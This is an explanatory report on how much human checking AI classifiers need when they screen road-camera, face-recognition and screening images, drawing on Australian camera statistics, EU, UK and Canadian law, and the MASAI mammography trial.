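# Human checking and accountability for AI classifiers that screen large volumes of footage

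## How classifiers screen footage and where people check the results

An AI classifier is software that assigns each image or video clip to a category, such as "possible offence" or "no offence". Police forces run classifiers on live video to look for faces on a watchlist. Ecologists run them on pictures from wildlife cameras, fisheries authorities on video from the decks of fishing vessels, and road authorities on photographs of passing drivers. These cameras produce more footage than their owners are willing to pay people to watch, so the classifier determines which small part a person sees.

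*Two weeks, 19,000 road offences* (Musa, 2026) reports on camera trailers that the West Midlands Combined Authority, a regional body in England, placed in Birmingham and Wolverhampton in March 2026. Over two weeks, the software flagged 17,225 possible seatbelt offences and 1,920 possible phone offences. A person still has to check whether each picture shows an offence, and the counts exclude any offences the software missed.

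A footage-screening system usually involves two organisations. The operator uses the classifier and acts on its outputs. The vendor supplies it and sometimes also employs the people who first check the results. There is no agreement on how much of the output people should check, or on who should be accountable when the system performs badly.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A developer trains a classifier on a large number of images that people have already labelled. Training adjusts the software's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new image a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the image resembles the labelled examples of what is being sought. A score of 0.8 means that the classifier ranks the image above one that scored 0.7, but it cannot be read as an 80 per cent chance of an offence unless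 someone has compared the scores with verified outcomes. For a video clip, the software commonly scores frames one at a time and combines the results. In face recognition, the score measures how similar a passing face is to a stored one.

Before a score can lead to any action, someone at the operator or the vendor has to choose a threshold. The classifier flags any item that scores above it. A flag indicates that the item may contain what the classifier is meant to look for.

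A classifier can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false positive is a flagged item that does not contain the thing sought. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* describes an apparent false positive from Queensland, Australia. A driver received a A$1,161 fine and four demerit points for having a phone on his lap, but the two photographs on the notice showed the phone in a windscreen mount. A human reviewer had approved the fine, so the mistake was no longer only the software's. A false negative is an item that contains the thing sought but is not flagged, and drivers don't publicly complain about these errors.

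The table uses invented numbers to show how the errors relate. It gives one classifier's results at two thresholds on the same 100,000 images, 100 of which show an offence.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence, flagged | 80 | 95 |
| No offence, flagged (false positive) | 80 | 1,000 |
| Offence, not flagged (false negative) | 20 | 5 |
| No offence, not flagged | 99,820 | 98,900 |
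| Precision | 50% | 8.7% |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 80 out of 160 at the higher threshold. Recall is the share of all true cases that the classifier flags, which is 80 out of 100 at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 finds 15 of the 20 offences that the classifier had missed, but it also adds 920 flags on people who did nothing wrong.

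The trade-off exists because the scores of offences and non-offences overlap. A dark seatbelt against a dark shirt may score much the same as no seatbelt, and a hand resting on a cheek may score much the same as a hand holding a phone. Any threshold low enough to catch the hard-to-see offences also flags some of the lookalikes. A better classifier separates the two groups further, which eases the trade-off, but with a given classifier the operator can only choose which error to have more of.

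The number of false positives for each correct flag depends on prevalence, the share of items in a set that are true cases. In the example, prevalence is 0.1 per cent. At the lower threshold the classifier wrongly flags only about 1 per cent of the innocent images, but there are so many of them that false positives outnumber correct flags by more than ten to one. If 10,000 of the 100,000 images showed an offence, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 9,500 of them along with about 900 innocent ones, and its precision would be about 91 per cent. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence in the footage used to measure it.

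Low prevalence also makes accuracy, meaning the share of all outputs that are right, nearly useless as a measure. At the 0.9 threshold, the classifier in the table is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be too.

Offences are also rare on real roads. In New South Wales, according to the state's transport secretary in Young Witness' *Mobile phone and seatbelt detection camera program expanded*, the cameras in 2025 caught someone breaking seatbelt laws in just under one in every 1,300 vehicles, and a driver illegally using a phone in about one in 1,200. These are rates of detected offences, and the true rates depend on how many offences the cameras missed and how many detections were wrong. But those errors would have to be very large for offending to actually be common.

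### Queensland's cameras in 2024

Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras are a useful case because official counts exist for each stage between the photograph and the fine. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the state's transport department first deployed the cameras, developed by the company Acusensus, in July 2021. The classifier looks partly for phone offences, which in Queensland include having a phone in the hand or resting on any part of the body while driving, even if the phone is switched off.

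The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) describes how images are processed. The camera photographs each vehicle, and the classifier examines the images at the roadside. It sends the flagged ones to the vendor, and the system deletes the rest. At the vendor, a person checks each flagged image and releases those that seem to show an offence; the others are soon deleted from the vendor's database. The released images go to the Queensland Revenue Office, the state body that handles fines. Its staff decide whether there was an offence, and state law requires an authorised officer to make that decision before any notice goes out. If they accept the case, the system generates a notice, which a contractor prints and posts. The driver receives copies of the images and can ask for a review or go to court.

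The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the yearly totals. In 2024 the classifier made 208.4 million assessments, using nine portable devices and cameras over twelve fixed lanes. The vendor's staff reviewed 2.7 million of them. The revenue office reviewed 137,000 potential offences, with two people looking at each, and issued 114,000 fines.

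The classifier screened out 98.7 per cent of the assessments without any person seeing them. The vendor's reviewers then rejected about 95 per cent of its flags, and the revenue office declined to issue a fine in about 17 per cent of the cases the vendor sent to it. If a flag counts as correct only when it led to a fine, the classifier's precision was about 4 per cent.

The 4 per cent figure is rough, but the errors are too small to bring it to 50 per cent. The classifier can assess the same photograph once for a phone and again for a seatbelt, so 208.4 million is the number of assessments, not of photographs or drivers. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, which makes the precision look higher than it was. Some people hold a seatbelt exemption, so a correct flag does not always lead to a fine, which makes the precision look lower.

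The Queensland Audit Office says the vendor reviews so many items in order to check more of the classifier's assessments while its accuracy improves. That suggests a deliberately low threshold, with cheap human checks to remove the false positives, although the audit gives no threshold. A precision of 4 per cent is therefore not a sign that the software is bad. The vendor's employees reduced an unusable number of flags to one that the revenue office could work through. They removed more than 2.5 million items, while the revenue office removed 23,000.

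Recall cannot be calculated from the four counts, because that would require knowing how many offences were among the 205.7 million assessments that no person reviewed. In February 2025 Michael Berkman, a member of the state parliament, asked the transport minister for the false positive and false negative rates in the system's testing data. The minister's reply, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contains neither rate. It confirms that the vendor carries out both the classification and the first human review, and it refers Berkman to the Treasurer. Berkman put the question again, this time to the Treasurer, in a further *Question on Notice* (2025) that April.

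The workload explains why the state built the system this way. Suppose one check takes five seconds, an illustrative figure that is probably an underestimate. Checking all 208.4 million assessments would take about 289,000 hours, or 170 full-time staff working 1,700 hours a year. Checking only the 2.7 million flagged ones would take 3,750 hours, or a little over two staff. The revenue office's stage, in which two people check each of 137,000 cases, adds only about 380 hours. If a check takes thirty seconds, all these workloads rise sixfold, but full review still takes 77 times as long as checking only the flagged assessments.

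A state government could employ the 170 people needed for full review, but they would mostly look at pictures of lawful drivers. Each fine would take about 1,800 checks, or two and a half hours. When reviewers see only flagged images, the vendor's staff need about 24 checks for each fine, which takes two minutes. Full review would also let strangers look into every passing car. The current arrangement limits this even for flagged images, because software crops out irrelevant details before the vendor's staff see them.

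### Four places for a person

An operator can have people check every item, every flagged item, a random sample, or the cases that somebody appeals. These options differ in cost and in which errors a person could find.

A person who checks every item can in principle find both false positives and false negatives, but the classifier then saves no labour and serves at most as a second opinion.

In Queensland, people review every item the classifier flags, and Victoria does the same, according to TAC's *How the cameras work*. This review can remove false positives but cannot find false negatives, because reviewers never see the unflagged items. In the terms of the table above, reviewers can raise the precision of what reaches drivers but not recall, and they lower recall each time they wrongly dismiss a real offence.

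In a sample audit, people check a random selection of outputs to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. This can catch errors in items that nobody flagged, provided that the selection includes them, but it does not help a driver whose image is outside the sample. The audit takes little work because the time needed depends on the size of the sample, not the volume of footage. At five seconds each, one person can check 10,000 images in about 14 hours. It is harder to determine how much such a small sample can show about missed offences when offences are this rare. Queensland's transport department runs weekly audits to verify that the classifier's results agree with human assessments, but the Queensland Audit Office does not describe them as random or indicate that they cover images the classifier discarded. Auditors also cannot check images that the roadside system has already deleted,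 so deletion protects drivers' privacy but destroys the evidence of false negatives.

The last place people check results is on appeal, where they look at a case only after someone complains. In Adelaide, camera cars photograph parked vehicles and flag possible breaches. According to techAU's *SA wants tickets on windscreens, not AI parking fines in the mail* (2026), the city council issued 31,373 fines through the system in 2024–25, received 2,199 requests for review and withdrew 563 fines. A quarter of the challenges succeeded, but 93 per cent of the fines drew no challenge. Some of those drivers were surely guilty, and others may have paid because arguing was more trouble than the fine, but the appeal figures don't show how many were in each group. Adelaide's officers also check the images before they issue a fine, so a person had already approved each of the 563 fines that were later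 withdrawn.

Appeal could become the only stage at which a person checks a phone or seatbelt camera fine in New South Wales. WhichCar, an Australian motoring site, reported in 2026 that the state's transport agency had proposed to drop human verification and automate the whole process from photograph to penalty notice, though the proposal had not yet gone before the state government. According to the same report, human reviewers had been rejecting over 15 per cent of the seatbelt cases that the classifier flagged. If the classifier and its threshold stayed the same, those cases would become fines, and the recipients would have to find the errors themselves.

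Operators can combine these arrangements, and Queensland has both review of every flag and a route of appeal. Public descriptions tend not to distinguish them clearly. IBTimes UK's *Woman Had Phone Face-Down on Her Lap While Driving*, an article on a Queensland fine, states that "all images are reviewed by an authorised officer before a penalty is issued." This is true of images that lead to a penalty, but more than 200 million assessments a year involve no review by an officer. The Queensland Government's own page, *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, explains more precisely that the software excludes images without a possible offence from further analysis.

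When an operator promises that a human checks every output, the promise usually covers only the outputs that the classifier flags. "No offence" is also an output, and by far the most common one. An unchecked "no offence" hardly matters to the driver in the picture, but it matters to other people on the road if the driver was holding a phone. It matters much more when the classifier is meant to find something that does harm if it goes unrecorded, such as an illegal catch on a fishing vessel.

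There are three views on what operators should do. One is that a person must confirm every output that leads to action against someone, such as a fine, a stop or an arrest. Another is that checking should increase with the stakes, with much less of it where an error would misidentify a bird than where it could cause a mistaken arrest. The third is that operators should answer for the system's overall results, meaning its error rates and the harm those errors cause, and should be free to decide how much per-item review is needed to keep those results acceptable.

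## The view that a person must confirm every output used against someone

On this view, a person must confirm every adverse output, meaning one that leads to action against someone. The person must look at the evidence and agree with the output before the operator acts, but nobody has to watch all the footage.

### Why a person should decide

A classifier compares an image with patterns from its training, while a person can draw on anything they know about cars, clothes and hands. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office on the Australian state's phone and seatbelt cameras, includes a picture of a wallet that could pass for a phone. Some of the context isn't in the image. A driver may hold a seatbelt exemption, and an officer who receives a face-recognition match can ask the person's name.

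Another argument is that the state owes the people it accuses a reason they can dispute. A driver can dispute "the phone is in your left hand" but not a score of 0.83. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture said on a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people rely on businesses and services partly because somebody has helped make the decision and is accountable for it. EU law has begun to recognise a related right. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of the part AI played in certain decisions that harmed them.

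This second argument holds even if the classifier makes few mistakes. If software that was right more often than any police officer issued fines by itself, the state would still be accusing people of offences without any official believing the accusation. One reply is that an officer could look at the picture later and give reasons if the driver asks. But this relies on drivers asking, and in Adelaide 93 per cent of parking fines went unchallenged.

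There is also a practical argument for checking early. If each check takes five seconds, an illustrative figure, Queensland's vendor spends about two minutes of staff time for each fine eventually issued. A driver with a wrong fine will probably spend much longer on the appeal, and no appeal can fully undo a wrongful arrest. The argument is weaker for live face recognition, because an officer may have to stop and speak to the person to tell whether a match is right, which makes the check part of the harm.

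The arguments from context and early correction hold only if reviewers catch mistakes. Even the argument from reasons requires the reviewer to form a view, because someone who approves everything has no reason of their own to give. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, said on the same podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when told that a human is involved, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

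### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so an operator can break the rule even if nobody complains.

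An organisation may still take such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The last exception is the relevant one for public cameras. A parliament could allow automatic phone fines if the law included safeguards. According to the ruling, these include measures to minimise errors and, at least, a right to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and challenge the decision.

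A driver could use those rights only after receiving the fine, so Article 22 does not fully adopt the view that a person must confirm each adverse output beforehand. A European law modelled on the New South Wales proposal, with automatic fines and human review on appeal, might well satisfy Article 22. The test for face recognition is stricter because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. An operator can base automated decisions on such data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

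The word "solely" leaves another gap. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an article from a London barristers' chambers, notes a long-standing concern that an operator might have one employee press "approve" at the end of an automated process, then claim that the decision was no longer solely automated.

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, dealt with a similar problem. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores creditworthiness. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described the method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

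The court applied three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and it had to have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition because it was automated. On the third, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Because lenders drew strongly on the score, producing it was already a decision under Article 22.

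The court also worried that the opposite answer could leave OQ without the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. SCHUFA would not owe it to OQ, because on that reading SCHUFA had decided nothing, and the lender generally wouldn't have it. As the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the maker of the score as well as the lender.

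The court was ruling on credit scores, but its reasoning could extend to cameras. If officers nearly always acted on a vendor's flag, the flag itself could count as the decision that Article 22 restricts, even though an officer signed each fine. If EU law applied in Queensland, a court would be unlikely to find this of the cameras there, because the vendor's reviewers reject about 95 per cent of the classifier's flags.

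A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court based its conclusion on a factual finding about how banks used the score. That makes the ruling hard to apply to an accurate classifier. If an operator raises the threshold until 98 per cent of flags are correct, a careful reviewer would approve about 98 per cent of them and a careless one would approve them all. Both could be said to draw strongly on the classifier, yet only the careful reviewer protects anybody. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what happened to the 2 per cent of flags that were wrong.

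### Police decisions and the UK's 2025 test

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, generally governs how police process personal data for criminal investigations. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A member state can authorise exceptions by law, but that law must provide appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 11 therefore allows a legislature to provide for human review after a decision instead of before it.

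Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. An employee's approval of every flag without looking would presumably not count as meaningful involvement. The Act sets no minimum review time or rate of disagreement, although ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful.

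The same Act also gave organisations more freedom to automate decisions that do not use specially protected data, such as biometric data that identifies someone. They must still tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention when asked. Similar rules apply to the police, with some differences. The UK has therefore made it harder to present a token check as human involvement, but it requires human involvement before the decision in fewer cases.

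Several other countries have rules of this general kind. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, and describes their requirements as similar to the EU's but less specific.

### The AI Act's two-person rule

The AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the decisions people make with them. Its main provision on human oversight, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses has no specific entry for phone or seatbelt cameras, so Article 14 may not apply to them.

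Under the AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that should lead them to reject it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act gives providers the duty to enable this awareness, and they call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers (the Act's word for operators) asymmetric.

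The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Operators must inform people when using certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them.

None of these general duties requires a person to confirm each output. An operator could meet them with someone who monitors the system and can intervene. Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, is the part of the AI Act closest to the view that a person must confirm every output used against someone. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes these systems as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Face recognition on a street camera is the standard example.

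Under paragraph 5, the operator may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may simply adopt it.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where two people need not verify the match, but only if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A legislature might take this position because a person on a live camera may be out of sight before two trained people have looked at the match. But these are also the uses in which a mistaken identification can lead to arrest or detention. The rule applies most firmly to operators such as shops and stadiums, where a mistake is likely to lead to staff throwing someone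 out.

The EU AI Act still requires some human involvement when police use face recognition. Article 26 forbids them to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on its output from recorded footage. For targeted searches for suspects, they also need authorisation from a judge or certain administrative authorities within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are making the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The Act generally bans live identification in public places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes when the ban applies, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces its exceptions, which include preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Even when live identification is permitted, the Act bars adverse legal decisions based solely on the match.

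The ban has applied since February 2025, but the duties in Articles 14 and 26, originally due to start on 2 August 2026, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The change was a response to compliance problems caused partly, according to the regulation, by delays in preparing technical standards. The regulation does not amend the GDPR, so Article 22 is unchanged.

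If a system intended for public authorities is already in use when the duties start, its provider and operator have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Other existing systems come under the rules only if their designs change significantly after the duties start. A shop that installs face recognition in 2027 and never significantly changes it might therefore never have to follow the two-person rule, even though the police exception does not cover shops.

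### Victoria's procedure

Victoria demands more human agreement for a seatbelt fine than the AI Act will demand for a face-recognition match. The state's justice department runs the camera programme through a contractor, Jenoptik Australia, which operates trailer-mounted cameras and manages the classifier. Jenoptik passes part of the verification work to a subcontractor. Images in which the classifier finds no offence go no further. VAGO describes what happens to the rest:

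1. A Jenoptik employee makes an initial check of each flagged image and rejects those that show no offence.
2. A team leader checks whether the camera session was valid, for example whether the trailer stood in the right place. An invalid session ends the case, whatever the picture shows.
3. Two employees then examine each remaining image independently, and they have to agree on the outcome.
4. If they disagree, a team leader decides. If the team leader is unsure, or if both employees were unsure, the image goes to Victoria Police.
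5. Victoria Police decides whether the driver or passenger committed an offence. Its staff can ask a supervisor about doubtful images, and only the police can issue the fine.

Before a fine is issued, people have normally judged the image at least four times: in the initial check, the two independent examinations and the police decision. The session check deals with a type of error that nobody could find by examining the photograph more closely. Employees can reject an image if they can't tell what the driver is holding, and Jenoptik meets with the police to review trends in the doubtful images it has sent them.

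Between July 2023 and September 2025, the cameras photographed 31,437,979 vehicles and the police issued 188,493 fines. For every 1,000 vehicles photographed, the classifier passed 147 images to human reviewers, who sent 7 potential offences to the police. The police issued 6 fines.

Jenoptik's reviewers therefore removed about 95 per cent of the flags, much as the vendor's staff did in Queensland. The police rejected about one in seven of the cases they received. VAGO rounds the figures to whole numbers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 20 per cent, but the police were not approving everything. If every flag had become a fine, the state would have issued about 4.6 million fines instead of 188,493.

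That last comparison overstates the need for human review, because nobody would automate fines with a classifier that flags one vehicle in seven. Without reviewers, the operator would have to raise the threshold and accept more missed offences. The figures show that Victoria's present settings depend on people, but they don't rule out a classifier accurate enough to issue fines alone.

VAGO concluded that the verification process was working as intended and that police decision-making reduced the risk of incorrect fines. It also found that Victoria Police has an incentive to be accurate, because it bears the cost and risk of court proceedings when a driver contests a fine. However, VAGO's figures cover how many images each stage removed and don't show how many of the 188,493 fines were wrong. Four people who check the same misleading image can all make the same mistake.

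### The outputs nobody confirms

In Victoria, the classifier discards the images of 853 vehicles in every 1,000 without anyone looking at them. This raises the question of why the state would trust software to clear these drivers if it doesn't trust the same software to decide who broke the law.

People who favour human confirmation can reasonably reply that the state owes individuals a justification when it acts against them. A driver whose phone the camera missed has no grounds for complaint, and other drivers have no personal right to see that driver fined. European law makes a similar distinction, since Article 22 protects people from decisions that significantly affect them, and the AI Act's rule on recorded footage concerns adverse legal effects. Criminal courts accept the same asymmetry when they acquit someone who is probably guilty.

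The reply mostly works for phone and seatbelt cameras. When a camera misses an offence, the road is about as dangerous as it would have been without the camera. The state has lost a chance to prevent harm, but it hasn't accused anyone falsely.

The reply fails when somebody depends on the classifier to find something. The AI Act allows police to use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a specific missing person. If the classifier overlooks a missing child in footage from a railway station, the police take no action against the child, so no rule about adverse outputs requires anybody to check. Nor does such a rule require a check when the classifier misses an illegal catch on a fishing vessel, which benefits the crew and harms those who obey the limits.

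A missing flag can also be used against someone. Suppose a suspect says he was at the station when the crime took place across town, and police search the station's footage for his face. A result of "no match" counts against him, because whether an output is adverse depends on how people use it. If the requirement covered this case, a reviewer would have to watch the footage to confirm that the man does not appear. That may be reasonable for one suspect, but as a general rule it would bring back the work that the classifier was meant to save.

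Even on the roads, misses can be unfair when they affect one group more than another. Of 1,000 unbelted drivers in light shirts and 1,000 in dark shirts, a classifier might flag 900 of the first group but only 600 of the second, because a missing belt is harder to see against dark cloth. If reviewers check all 1,500 flags and correctly confirm every one, each fine is justified, but drivers in light shirts receive 50% more fines for the same conduct. This hardly matters for shirts but would matter a great deal if the difference followed skin colour. The reviewers could not discover the difference from the flags alone, because they never see the images of the 500 drivers the classifier missed.

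## The view that checking should increase with the stakes

People who want checking to increase with the stakes would base the amount of checking on how much harm an error would do, whoever suffers it. Reviewers' time is limited, and time spent on pictures of deer can't be spent on pictures of suspects. They therefore think the operator should send reviewers where an uncaught error would do the most harm, and let the classifier work alone where errors hardly matter. By contrast, a rule that a person must confirm every adverse output requires the same check for a parking fine as for an arrest, and no check when a classifier overlooks a missing child.

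### Weighing a check against an error

A simple rule makes this view precise. The operator should check an item when

*p* × *d* × *C* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the classifier's output is wrong, and *d* is the chance that a reviewer notices an error when there is one. *C* is the harm caused by an error that nobody catches, and *c* is the cost of a check. A check prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, so the average harm prevented per check is *p* × *d* × *C*. The operator pays *c* for every check, including those that find nothing.

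The table applies the rule to three kinds of output. All the numbers are invented.

| | Wildlife image | Traffic fine | Facial recognition stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the output is wrong (*p*) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chance the reviewer notices (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of an uncaught error (*C*) | $0.20 | $300 | $5,000 |
| Harm prevented per check (*p* × *d* × *C*) | $0.009 | $4.80 | $250 |
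| Cost of a check (*c*) | $0.05 | $0.50 | $20 |
| Check it? | No | Yes | Yes |

In the wildlife example, an error makes an animal count slightly worse. A five-cent check prevents less than one cent of harm, and it would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than $1.11.

The $300 for a wrong fine includes the driver's money and the time an appeal takes. Suppose one in 2,000 of the images that the traffic classifier does not flag hides an offence, and each missed offence costs other road users $100. Checking one of these images prevents four cents of harm and costs 50 cents, so the operator should leave them unchecked. The rule supports what Queensland and Victoria do, which is to review the flagged images and discard the rest, without relying on a right to justification. But if a missed item cost $10,000, as an unrecorded illegal catch might, the same check would prevent $4 of harm, and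 the operator should check the "nothing found" outputs too, even though nobody is accused.

The rule also applies to the number of reviewers. After one check of the traffic fines, about 0.4 per cent of those that remain are wrong, because the reviewer missed a fifth of the errors. A second check is worth about 98 cents and a third about 20, so the operator should pay for two checks in total. This assumes that the second reviewer notices four-fifths of the errors that the first one missed. If those errors are harder than average and *d* falls to 0.3, the second check is worth only 37 cents and the operator should stop at one.

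For the facial recognition stop, the $20 cost of a check includes the time of the person stopped. The check is still worth far more than it costs if the officer often notices bad matches, but it costs more than it saves if the officer notices fewer than 4 per cent of them. If the officer notices one in 1,000, each check prevents an average of 50 cents of harm. If the officer never notices one, the check prevents no harm, however much a wrongful stop would cost.

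High stakes therefore don't justify adding a check that doesn't work. An operator who adds a second inattentive reviewer gets almost no benefit for the money. In the same example, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.6 would prevent another $50 of harm per alert, so the operator could spend up to $50 per alert on clearer pictures or more time for each decision.

Operators rarely know *p* or *d* separately, but they can see how many outputs their reviewers reject. If few rejections are mistaken, the rejection rate is roughly *p* × *d*. In New South Wales, reviewers had been rejecting over 15 per cent of flagged seatbelt cases. If a wrong fine costs $300, each of those checks would be worth about $45. A 50-cent check would cost more than it saved only if reviewers rejected fewer than one case in 600, and a rate that low might only mean that careless reviewers were missing errors.

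### How official rules grade the stakes

Governments usually sort systems into levels and attach duties to each level, rather than assigning a monetary value to errors. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four levels for software that federal institutions use in administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit.

| Level | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision | Experts consulted before launch | Approval to operate |
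|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Software alone | At least one | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | At least two | Deputy head of the institution |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | At least two | Treasury Board |

An institution can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Staff training also increases, from none at Level I to recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers software that only assists an officer, so an institution cannot avoid the directive by having someone sign each decision.

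The government amended the directive in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability. Human involvement still increases with the level.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is the questionnaire that determines the level. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and Level III begins at 51 per cent of that maximum. The questions about how decisions could affect people, the economy and the environment are worth at most 52 points, slightly less than the questions about the system's data. The level is therefore a looser measure than *C*, which counts only the harm from an error.

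Another 41 questions cover measures that reduce risk, such as audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for these questions gets a 15 per cent deduction from its risk score. A system that scores 90 points, or 53 per cent, is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which moves it to Level II, where the software may decide alone. The measures may well be worth having, but a reviewer might prevent a wrong decision that an audit trail would only help someone reconstruct afterwards.

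The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four broad classes. It bans a few uses and attaches the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 to high-risk ones, which include face recognition on street cameras where the Act permits it. For some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, it mainly requires disclosure. It leaves the rest largely alone, and software that counts deer would normally be in this group. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which resembles *p* × *C*. The definition leaves out *d*, so a use with inattentive reviewers belongs to the same class as one with careful reviewers.

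Queensland may move towards a similar gradation. Its government asks agencies to assess the ethical risks of each AI system they use and offers them a standard form. Some agencies told the Queensland Audit Office that the form may be too complex for low-risk systems. The auditor recommended guidance on alternative assessments for these systems, and the responsible department agreed. This would reduce the paperwork before a system starts work but would not affect how many outputs a person checks afterwards. Both proposals still rest on the same reasoning, that assessing harmless systems leaves officials less time for dangerous ones.

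### A trial of graded review in breast screening

The best test of graded review comes from breast screening, which uses still X-rays rather than video. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each examination. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a classifier's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read each examination that scored below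 10, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists displayed these marks only after a first look without them. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

Nobody can know on the day of screening how many cancers it has missed. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that result, and the table combines it with the earlier results.

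| | AI-graded reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, assumed a pace of 50 readings an hour. At that pace, the saving is about 970 hours of work.

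The interval-cancer result is less decisive. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers in the AI group in return for the lighter workload. The rate was 12 per cent lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore gives good evidence that graded reading isn't much worse than double reading, but doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

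The earlier analysis shows why it can be sensible to assign readers by score. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, the radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 examinations that scored 1 to 7, one in 212 that scored 8 or 9, and one in 14 that scored 10. Suppose a first reader misses 15 per cent of cancers and a second reader would notice half of those (both figures are invented). The second reader would then have to read about 67,000 examinations that scored 1 to 7 to find one extra cancer, but only about 190 that scored 10.

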